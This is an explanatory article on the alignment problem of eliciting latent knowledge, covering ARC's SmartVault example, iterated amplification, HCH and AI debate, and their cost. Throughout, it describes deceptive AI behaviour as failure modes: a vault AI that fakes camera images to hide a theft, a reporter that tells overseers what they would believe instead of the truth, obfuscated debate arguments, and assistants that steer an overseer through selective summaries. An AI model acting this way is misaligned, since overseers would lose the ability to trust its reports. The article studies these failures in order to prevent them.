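# Iterated amplification and debate as answers to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the objection that they cost too much

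## What eliciting latent knowledge asks for, and what "competitive" means

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to train an AI system to report truthfully what it has worked out about the world when humans cannot observe the facts and so cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, identified the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, lists ELK as one of two central subproblems that most of ARC's work tries to solve.

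Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and debate are meant to extend what a human overseer can judge. In IDA, the overseer hands parts of a question to AI assistants, while in debate, two AIs argue opposite sides. Researchers have offered both as answers to ELK, and ARC's main objection is that they may cost too much.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which is a building that holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

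The core of that AI is the predictor, a trained model that uses what the camera has shown so far to forecast what it will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. People rate some of these forecasts by how good they look, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast has a high predicted rating.

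Raters can judge the forecast for an action sequence without understanding the sequence itself. This lets the vault use plans far too complicated for its owner to follow, but it is also dangerous, because a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture earns the same rating as one that stops the thief. The raters see an untouched diamond in every case. The stronger the search, the more likely it is to find such deceptive plans.

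The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues object to relying on this because it may stop working once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough, and because it leaves people adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. The owner could also refuse to build an AI that picks plans nobody understands, but if such systems work very well, someone else will have a strong incentive to build one.

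ARC's preferred remedy is to ask the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber is about to tamper with the camera. The tampering must be part of the computation behind the forecast, and in that sense the predictor "knows" about it. Anyone can understand the statement that the diamond has left the room. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still there?" and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

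### Two reporters with the same score

To question the predictor, a developer has to add a second output to its network, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. The reporter takes questions in ordinary language and uses the predictor's internal computation to answer them. The obvious way to train it is to have humans write the right answers for situations they fully understand, and hope that it also answers truthfully in situations they do not understand.

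This can fail because two different reporters would pass the training. To define the difference precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The two nets may describe the world with different variables. The predictor's could have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

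The desired reporter, the direct translator, maps the first net onto the second. It searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and sets the owner's variable to match. The undesired reporter, the human simulator, takes only the images and actions from the predictor and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Scott Alexander, 2022) illustrates the problem with a photograph taped over the camera lens. The question in every row below is "Is the diamond in the room?"

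| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks off with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes up a photo, clumsily | A hand, then a crooked photo | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes up a photo, perfectly | The diamond | None that anyone can trust | No | Yes |

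Only the first three rows can go into the training set. The two reporters give identical answers on those rows, so they have the same loss, the number that measures a model's errors and that training tries to reduce. Another million rows of the same kind would leave their losses equal. If a careless labeller adds the fourth row with the answer "yes", the direct translator will have the higher loss, because the human simulator reproduces the labeller's mistake and the direct translator gives the correct answer.

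When the direct translator and the human simulator have equal loss, the training method's biases can still favour one of them. A developer can add to these biases by penalising reporters that are complex or slow. Such penalties could favour the direct translator, because it only looks up an answer that the predictor has already found, while the human simulator has to model human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to the complexity penalty. The human model has a fixed size, while the translator can grow more complex as the predictor grows, so the human simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. They thought a penalty on computation was more promising but left open whether it would work.

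### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests such ideas on paper, in a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder states which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or impossible. If that argument fails, ARC rejects the strategy.

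One round of the game leads directly to IDA and debate. The builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. The training data now includes some deceptions that an observer would miss, so a reporter that imitates an observer gets those cases wrong. The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which makes the best inferences anyone could make with human concepts and so checks for every trick a human operator might think of. This simulator passes the new training set but still misses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder's natural next move is to have AI systems teach the humans more.

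The breaker can win with a wrong answer only if it meets three conditions. First, the model must understand the question. Being able to predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms is enough to show this. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, unlike a thief replacing its atoms one by one over many years. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong, as when it correctly predicts all the visible consequences of a theft but denies that the theft took place. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows". They rely on human judgement, arguing that the strategies proposed so far fail in ways that are hard to dispute.

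The Alignment Research Center (ARC) deliberately sets a strict standard because it fears that a method that works on AI of about human ability may break down soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. In *My research methodology*, Christiano rejects a proposal if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned system or turns out to be uncompetitive. ARC acknowledges that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit some structure in realistic models.

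An objection that wins this game therefore shows how a method could fail, but not how likely that failure is. This also applies to objections about cost. In 2021, Christiano put the odds that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 when he resumed leadership of the centre, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals now focus on finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave.

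### The unaligned benchmark

ARC judges whether a method is too expensive by comparing it with the unaligned benchmark, the system a developer would train if safety were no concern. Formally, the benchmark consists of a model architecture, a loss, and an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the model to reduce that loss. For the SmartVault, it is the system without a reporter.

A solution to ELK has to supply a modified model that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The finished model must run in similar time to the benchmark and do about as well on the original loss when it isn't being asked questions. When it is asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. This last condition is the core of ELK, and the others rule out systems that meet it but that nobody would choose to use.

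Christiano and colleagues call a solution competitive if it "uses only a small amount more computation than training the unaligned benchmark". They give no figure for "small", but they add in a footnote that the computation should ideally scale sublinearly with the benchmark's. This makes sense as a condition on the overhead, meaning the computation needed beyond the benchmark's own. The overhead is sublinear if its ratio to the benchmark's computation falls towards zero as the benchmark's computation grows. An overhead fixed at 10% of the benchmark's computation fails this ideal, although many people would still call it small.

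How fast the overhead grows can matter far more than its present size. Suppose a benchmark costs 10,000 units and two safety methods each add 1,000 units, or 10%. The first method's overhead grows with the square root of the benchmark's cost, and the second's grows with that cost to the power 1.5. When the benchmark costs 100 million units, the first method adds 0.1%, while the second adds ten times the benchmark's cost. Measuring the overhead on today's models would not distinguish the two methods unless the measurements covered several model sizes.

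Christiano had set the same bar in an earlier essay, *Desiderata for AI alignment*, but applied it more broadly: the share of resources that goes to alignment research and running overhead should shrink towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. The essay gives two main reasons for this strictness. First, a looser standard invites wishful thinking, because it is fairly easy to see that a method is competitive but very hard to see how far short an uncompetitive one falls. Second, no developer can adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because rivals who accept more risk will build more efficient systems. Preventing that takes domestic regulation and international agreement. Christiano expects that society will accept some overhead for reliable alignment, and that coordination gets harder as the overhead grows.

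Theory alone often can't establish how many more resources the aligned version of a system needs. An argument might show that the increase is by some bounded factor but leave unclear, as Christiano remarks in *My research methodology*, whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. Finding out requires experiments at several scales.

### Which costs count

This extra cost is generally called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019, crediting the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The cost includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system.

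Three of these costs behave differently and need separate names. Training cost is the computation used to produce a model, and it is incurred once per model. Running cost is the computation used each time the model is run, so it grows with the number of users. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposes measuring lost performance as the extra running computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, the alignment tax is 100%.

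The third is human time, meaning the hours people spend labelling examples, judging answers and building the system. Leike counts researchers' time, pay for human feedback and computation as development taxes, and delay before release as a separate tax. ARC's formal conditions limit training computation and running time but not human hours. This is a gap for methods that rely on human judgement, because a developer can buy more chips much faster than it can find additional competent judges.

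"Competitive" also has a wider use, which Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, splits in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could afford the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Learning by trial and error in a complicated real-world environment could fail on training competitiveness, however able the resulting agent, since it may cost far more than plain language modelling. In an example from *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an AI that avoids having any large effect on the world might be cheap to train but useless as an adviser to a head of government. Kokotajlo groups building and operating costs together and adds a further test, whether the system can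 be ready soon enough.

ARC's limit on training computation is a demand for training competitiveness, but it is measured only against the benchmark, whereas Hubinger's test depends on how far ahead the careful developers are. A method that doubled the computation needed for training would fail ARC's test but could pass Hubinger's if the team using it had a long enough lead.

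## How iterated amplification would draw out what a model knows

Christiano proposed IDA before he wrote the ELK report. He gave one reason for wanting it in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The person in charge can approve the design and see how it turns out, or refuse because they don't understand it. But always refusing in such cases would permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do.

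A developer faces a similar choice in training, as Cotra (2018) explains in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme (IDA). The developer can reward an AI for its results, which may lead it to discover strategies no human would have thought of. But the reward only approximates what people want, and very effective pursuit of a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. The developer can instead train the AI to copy human experts. This is safer, though not entirely safe, and it limits the AI to roughly human ability. IDA is an attempt to get past that limit using only the safer kind of training.

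### The loop

The scheme needs a person, H, and a series of trained models, A0, A1, A2 and so on.

1. The developer trains A0 to imitate how H handles a task.
2. H takes on a harder question, splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of A0, and combines their answers. This is amplification.
3. The developer trains a new model, A1, to give the combined answers directly, without the splitting. This is distillation.
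4. H takes on still harder questions with copies of A1, the developer distils the results into A2, and the cycle continues.

Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A0 can't do anything that H can't, but it works faster and H can run many copies at once. One copy finds a time for the client's weekly meeting, another chooses lunch and a third balances the budget. With their help, H makes better decisions than a person could alone.

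DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, and a slow search used the suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, which made the next search stronger. In IDA, a person takes the place of the search algorithm and decides how to divide each question. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as building a training signal for difficult problems out of solutions to easier ones, so that nobody has to judge a hard answer all at once. The paper also reports trying the method on small algorithmic tasks.

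### HCH and the cost of approaching it

If every step works perfectly, A1 answers as H would with a team of assistants as good as H, and A2 answers as H would if each assistant also had a team. In 2016, Christiano described the limit of this series, which he calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. In effect, they can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano considered HCH the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely. Nobody can build HCH, but IDA aims to approximate it.

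Distillation makes the approximation affordable. Suppose each question splits into ten subquestions and the splitting continues for six levels below the original question. Count one call each time a person, or a model standing in for a person, deals with one question. The full tree then takes

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 calls

to produce a single answer. With distillation, H makes one call and ten copies of the latest model make one each. An amplified answer therefore takes eleven calls, however deep the tree that the latest model has learned to imitate.

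| Model | What it imitates | Calls per training answer with full trees | Calls per training answer with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | H alone | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | H with one level of assistants | 11 | 11 |
| A2 | H with two levels | 111 | 11 |
| A3 | H with three levels | 1,111 | 11 |
| A6 | H with six levels | 1,111,111 | 11 |

If each model from A1 to A6 trains on a million questions, the six rounds take 66 million calls. Answering a million questions with full six-level trees would take about 1.1 trillion calls, roughly 17,000 times as many. Adding a seventh level would require 11 million more calls for training, but would multiply the calls for the full trees by ten. After training, A6 answers a question in a single call.

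These figures leave out the million answers for training A0 and the computation that distillation uses. They also don't show how much human time is needed. H personally makes six million of the 66 million calls, which at ten minutes each would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. A developer would want a model to take over most of H's part as well.

The saving depends on each distilled model answering as well as what it imitates. Suppose H never makes a mistake, but each distillation introduces independent errors into 1% of answers, and one wrong subanswer spoils the answer above it. A0 is then right 99% of the time, A1 about 90%, A2 about 33%, and A3 almost never. On real questions, a wrong subanswer may not always spoil the answer, and H can build in checks. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 post *Prize for probable problems* suggested having assistants solve a problem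 in several ways and treating disagreement as a warning. However, each check adds calls, and identical copies may all make the same mistake.

Accuracy isn't the only thing the process has to preserve. Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary for IDA to work:

- Distillation must not introduce aims that the overseer doesn't share.
- A system that H builds from aligned assistants must itself be aligned.
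- At least some people must be able to keep extending their abilities without limit, given enough assistants, memory and time.

Cotra expected the finished model to be competitive to run because it is an ordinary trained model with an unusual training history. She left open whether developers could afford the training. Christiano wrote in the discussion of his prize that a constant overhead, such as one or ten times the unaligned system's cost, would make him pessimistic, and that he would consider the approach doomed if the overhead grew faster than that cost.

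### What the overseer has to know

A developer can distil by pure imitation, or by training the new model to give answers that H and the assistants score highly. Scoring doesn't require the model to reproduce human behaviour exactly, but the model may learn to exploit whatever the scorers overlook. Christiano calls the task of preventing this informed oversight. The overseer must know what the model knows, at least where that knowledge affects how an answer should be judged.

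An overseer can be more capable than an AI overall and still not know everything the AI knows. Suppose an AI writes a story and copies a passage from an obscure book in its training data. An overseer with much better literary judgement could still give it full marks, because nobody can search every book. If the overseer rewarded only what it could confirm was beneficial, the AI would have no incentive to use its extra knowledge to help, and the method would no longer be competitive. The owner of the SmartVault has the same problem, because the predictor's forecast depends on tampering that the owner knows nothing about.

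Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define an overseer that would never be at this disadvantage. He first asks what a computation can be said to believe, and accepts any reasonable way of deciding. An observer might ask the computation questions, or infer a chess program's beliefs from its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 if the number had been composite, the observer might conclude that the program "knows" the number is prime. Christiano takes the overseer's answers as its beliefs.

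The overseer is universal if its beliefs are at least as good as any that someone could reasonably ascribe to the computation. To make "at least as good" precise, let E₁ be the overseer's expectations, E₂ those ascribed to the model, and E those of an outside observer, such as the developer. For this observer, E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

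E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best guess about X equals their best guess about the overseer's estimate of X. Let X be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer gives a 10% chance that the diamond is there, while the beliefs ascribed to the predictor give 95%. If the overseer dominates the predictor, the observer should settle on 10%, because the overseer has already accounted for anything useful in the predictor's beliefs.

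This definition depends on who the observer is. It can give a developer good reason to trust an overseer, but it can't guarantee that the overseer is right. It also requires the overseer to know every fact that the observer knows, which Christiano regarded as a flaw that a better definition would remove.

No fixed overseer could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the model's. He hoped the overseer would need only slightly more compute than the model, for example a constant multiple of what the model uses. It could also inspect the model's internal activity or training data for hints. Even so, if checking a case takes a constant multiple of the compute needed to run the model on it, the overhead will be sublinear only if the overseer checks a shrinking share of the training cases as models grow.

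An amplified overseer would find some kinds of model much harder to match than others. In the easiest of Christiano's examples, the model makes deductions from a few rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." An overseer with access to the training data can see that the rules explain the data well, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the same deductions.

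It is harder to draw out what a model knows when it simulates a room atom by atom. The model may in some sense know what Alice and Bob are doing there, but the overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that relates atoms to people. The direct translator has to make the same kind of connection when it finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space. Christiano hoped that finding this hypothesis wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation.

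The hardest case is a model whose unfamiliar method works without a known explanation. Christiano's example makes forecasts by filling in a table of numbers to maximise a particular mathematical quantity. There may be an argument for why the numbers reflect the world, but it could be much longer and harder to find than the method. He doubted that every good method has such an argument, so the overseer would have to learn to trust and interpret the method from its record of success. These opaque computations worried him most, and he thought none of the practical overseers he had described would be universal without additional ideas.

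### An amplified overseer in the SmartVault

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification produces honest and capable assistants. The assistants improve a person's understanding as far as they can and help the person operate the vault. The person then labels what happened.

Suppose an attack corrupts the camera's picture by reading one memory location over and over. This looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that rapid reads can disturb neighbouring memory cells. An amplified operator could ask whether any sequence of actions would change the picture without touching the camera. One assistant finds out where the vault stores the image, another lists the actions that use nearby memory, and a third works out what thousands of rapid reads would do to the surrounding cells. Each can pass parts of its question to other assistants. The operator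 combines the answers, carries out the attack, removes the diamond and labels the case "no", although the camera still shows a diamond.

A reporter that simulates an unaided person answers "yes" here and gets a higher loss than the direct translator. Amplification has supplied a trustworthy label for a kind of perfect deception that had none before.

An amplified overseer could also question the reporter about plans the vault's AI chose for itself. If the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, the overseer can ask where the diamond was at each moment, what each actuator did and what a second camera would have shown. Assistants can check these answers against one another and against known physics. A human simulator could still pass by giving a consistent but false account, so the questioning helps only where the assistants understand something the simulated human doesn't.

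If they had to make a powerful AI safe at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would push amplification and debate as far as possible and combine them with deliberately tricky cases, which they thought might well catch many bad reporters. They would also train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor couldn't reliably infer what human evaluators could detect.

Catching many bad reporters still doesn't solve ELK, because a more sophisticated human simulator could imitate the amplified person instead of the unaided one. This would be harmless if the amplified overseer were universal, meaning that it knew everything the predictor knew. Simulating the overseer would then give the same answers as translating the predictor's knowledge, so it wouldn't matter which reporter the training produced. But if the overseer misses something, the simulator can give wrong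 answers about it, and training won't penalise them.

### Can thinking be divided up?

Both HCH and universality require that a large enough team, whose members each handle a small question, can carry out any reasoning that works. Yudkowsky challenged this in 2018, asking how agents who understood arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. People who know only arithmetic might never think of the method, even if its calculations consist entirely of arithmetic. Christiano replied that the disagreement was empirical and hoped that experiments would resolve it. Critics later asked whether even an unlimited HCH would discover all of science.

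Yudkowsky also argued that an exact imitation of a person would be harder to create than superintelligence, and that an inexact one would bring back the dangers of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Christiano replied that he wasn't aiming for exact imitation and planned to rely instead on a strong overseer and on training techniques that improve a model's worst-case behaviour. This plan makes IDA depend heavily on informed oversight, which he acknowledged in *Prize for probable problems* might be impossible even if amplification worked quite well.

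John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that hard problems split cleanly into parts. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a 2018 critique, illustrates one reason they might not. An assistant driving someone to an important meeting has to decide whether it may run over a pigeon. The answer could depend on whether the pigeon is common or the last male of its species, and more generally on the purpose of the trip and the risks worth taking. If every assistant needs the full context, there is much less reason to split the task.

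Putting the pieces back together is also a problem, according to the same critique, because H relies on the assistants for summaries, and they could push H towards almost any decision by choosing which truths to include. This is a serious concern for ELK, since an overseer who relies only on summaries can miss tampering that they leave out. Christiano's answer to such worries is to train assistants to be corrigible, meaning that they try to help the user and keep the user in control. He hoped that a model could learn this more easily, and with more tolerance for error, than human values in full. Yet he awarded half his prize money to Wei Dai, mainly for points about how difficult it would be to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

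Christiano listed indivisible thinking among the obstacles that might defeat his approach. He wrote that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to decompose safely. One commenter on his prize gave creative insight as an example. People sometimes work on a problem for years before a solution suddenly occurs to them, and they can't describe the search that led to it. It is unclear how H could divide up a process that H can't observe.

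Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can produce creative behaviour, amplification can too. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, could search only a small part of the game tree, but it learned to imitate the result quickly and used what it had learned to search deeper. Another commenter worked through the simpler case of finding a string of ones and zeros that meets some condition. There are about a million strings of length 20, and each extra digit doubles the number. A team can search the short strings exhaustively and distil a model that has learned which beginnings rarely lead to a solution. That model lets the team skip much of the search through longer strings.

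The first commenter objected that a shortcut for short strings might not transfer. For instance, a model might learn that the first digit almost always follows a simple rule, but this doesn't help once H has fixed the first digit and asked for the rest. The second commenter suggested training the model to estimate how likely each partial string is to lead to a solution, so that H could try the most promising ones first, but conceded that this might not fix the problem entirely. Christiano thought the search itself was less difficult than doing it without introducing harmful optimisation, and his comparison with AlphaZero doesn't address that danger.

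Asking smaller questions may also make the system safer but less capable. Smaller questions leave less room for an input to mislead the person answering, but they exclude skills that people can't break into steps. A system that works only in small pieces might translate worse than a good human translator, who relies on a feel for both languages. The first commenter concluded that IDA could be aligned or match the best systems, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to compete only with certain forms of reinforcement learning, not with every way an AI might acquire a skill. That restriction is a bigger problem for ELK, because the SmartVault's predictor can learn any pattern that improves its forecasts, including patterns that nobody can break into steps.

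## How debate would draw out what a model knows

In IDA, a person has to work out how to split each question, whereas debate leaves that work to AI systems that compete to persuade the person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate at OpenAI while trying to understand amplification better, and proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Irving later developed it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with researchers at Google DeepMind.

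Debate is meant for tasks that are too hard for a person to supervise alone. A person can sometimes show an AI what to do, or may at least recognise a good result, such as a robot's backflip. If the result is too hard to judge, a second AI could point out a flaw in it. The person may not be able to tell whether the flaw is real, so the first AI could point out a flaw in the criticism, and so on. The debate continues until the person can tell which side is right.

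### One round of the game

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The developer gives two AI debaters the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, and training adjusts both debaters to win more often.

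The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they gain nothing by deceiving the judge together. Both debaters can be copies of one network, which improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One debater, Alice, writes a large change to a program, and the other, Bob, looks for mistakes. Bob claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice works through the function and argues that the value is right. Bob then disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

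To save human time, the developer can train another model to predict the judges' verdicts and use it for most debates. The finished system can stop after step 2 and give its answer, so debate need not add to the running cost. But an AI may need more capacity to argue for an answer than to know it. Irving and colleagues accepted that debate might therefore produce weaker systems than unrestricted training. They hoped the difference would be small, partly because looking for counterarguments is a good way to think.

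### The bet on honesty

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, they hope that training will approach an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its own strategy, and that both debaters will be honest there. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives the same reason for training by self-play, that the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher reward.

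Training an AI to be convincing might also train it to deceive. Irving and colleagues reply that nobody assigns a debater a false answer to defend. The rules also favour honesty, because a debater can win by exposing one false statement, however many good points the other side has made.

But the judge has to recognise the flaw. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a false answer that sounds right could survive a sound rebuttal. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or avoiding questions on which people judge badly. They think the central claim needs to be tested in each setting. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped only when the judge was capable enough.

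### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues also asked which problems debate could, in principle, help a judge answer. They replaced the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is such a judge with which perfectly played debates always reach the right answer.

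PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding who wins a Go position under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. A computer can explore the possible games one at a time and reuse the same memory, but the number of games is enormous.

The proof treats a debate as a game of this kind. If Alice argues that a claim q is true, then q is true exactly when

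∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ from Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts the claim. With no statements, H can settle only questions it can answer alone, and with one, it can also settle questions whose answers it can check once it sees them. If the number of statements grows with the length of the question, H can settle questions in PSPACE.

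All the possible statements and replies form a tree. With ten choices at each turn, a debate of 20 statements has 100 billion billion possible paths. The judge reads only one, but if both debaters play perfectly, that path gives the same verdict as the whole tree. If Alice is right, she has a good answer to whatever Bob says, so she wins. If she is wrong, Bob can steer the debate to a point where her claim fails.

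Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an example about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half with the false count.

| Claim in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
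| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. If the total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong, so Alice can't avoid this outcome. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a trillion numbers would take 40 rounds.

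This makes the judge's work easy but not the debaters'. Alice needs a count for every range that comes up, and Bob has to know which count is wrong. The theorem assumes both have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. A debater with limited computing power may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into many plausible steps. Later versions of debate are designed to prevent this.

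### Cross-examination

Narrowing a dispute by repeatedly halving it takes many exchanges. In cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation at once, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read. They represent the computation as a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The first log₂(s) bits show which gate Bob has chosen, and the other three are that gate's inputs and output. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads at most 23 bits. They also proved that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

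These figures measure human time, which ARC's definition of "competitive" leaves out. They don't limit the computation that training requires. Alice still has to produce a million values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters.

Cross-examination also stops a debater from changing its story. In another version, Bob can question a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. If Alice used a word in one sense to support one step and in another to support the next, the copy's answer will either commit Alice to one sense or expose the inconsistency.

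### Two debaters in the SmartVault

To use debate for ELK, a developer could attach two reporters to the same predictor and have them debate whether the diamond is still in the room. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

Suppose the vault's AI proposes a plan, and the predictor forecasts that the camera will show the diamond throughout. Alice says the diamond will still be there, and Bob says a thief will have taken it. Bob points to the moment when a mechanical arm will raise a photograph in front of the lens. Alice replies that the arm is only cleaning the lens. Bob asks the judge to run the predictor on the same plan without that movement, and the new forecast shows an empty pedestal.

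The judge can settle the dispute without understanding the plan or the predictor, but only because neither debater can alter the list of planned actions or the predictor's forecast. Irving and colleagues note that debate can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

A human simulator would have answered "yes" in this case, because the original forecast looks normal, and lost the debate, while the direct translator would have answered "no" and won. Debate therefore rewards the right reporter in a case that nobody could have labelled by watching the camera. As with amplification, a more sophisticated simulator could still imitate the better-informed judge, but this matters only where even the best debate misses the truth.

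The method works less well when the tampering depends on a concept that people don't have. Suppose certain voltage patterns make the camera's chip repeat an old image, through an effect no scientist has described. Bob calls the effect "drift" and claims that the plan will cause it, but Alice denies this.

Irving and colleagues give an example from advanced mathematics in which someone who doesn't know the terms can still see that a conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. The judge could likewise accept that if drift repeats old images and the plan causes drift, then the plan will repeat an old image. But the judge can't tell whether a particular voltage pattern causes drift. If Bob can explain it only through more unfamiliar concepts, the debate may reach its limit before it gets to anything the judge can check. Because the camera shows a diamond, Alice could then win with the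 wrong answer.

Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the debate can't settle the question. The owner could then reject the plan, which is safe. But if many of the vault's best plans depend on such effects, the owner would give up much of what the unaligned benchmark can do.

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* proposes a different use of debate, in which debaters argue over the vault's actions before it takes them. This would train the vault's AI to choose plans it can defend, instead of adding a reporter to an AI trained some other way. This approach could avoid some deceptive plans, but the judge would still have to understand the arguments for and against each plan.

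### What debate changes from IDA

Debate and amplification divide the work differently, but in theory they can solve equally hard problems, since polynomially long debates and polynomially deep trees of subquestions both reach the complexity class PSPACE.

| | IDA | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer trains | One model, to reproduce the answers of a person with AI assistants | Two debaters, to win the judge's verdict |
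| Who breaks the question down | The person, or a model that imitates the person | The debaters, by choosing which point to dispute |
| What the person does | Asks subquestions and combines the answers | Decides who won |

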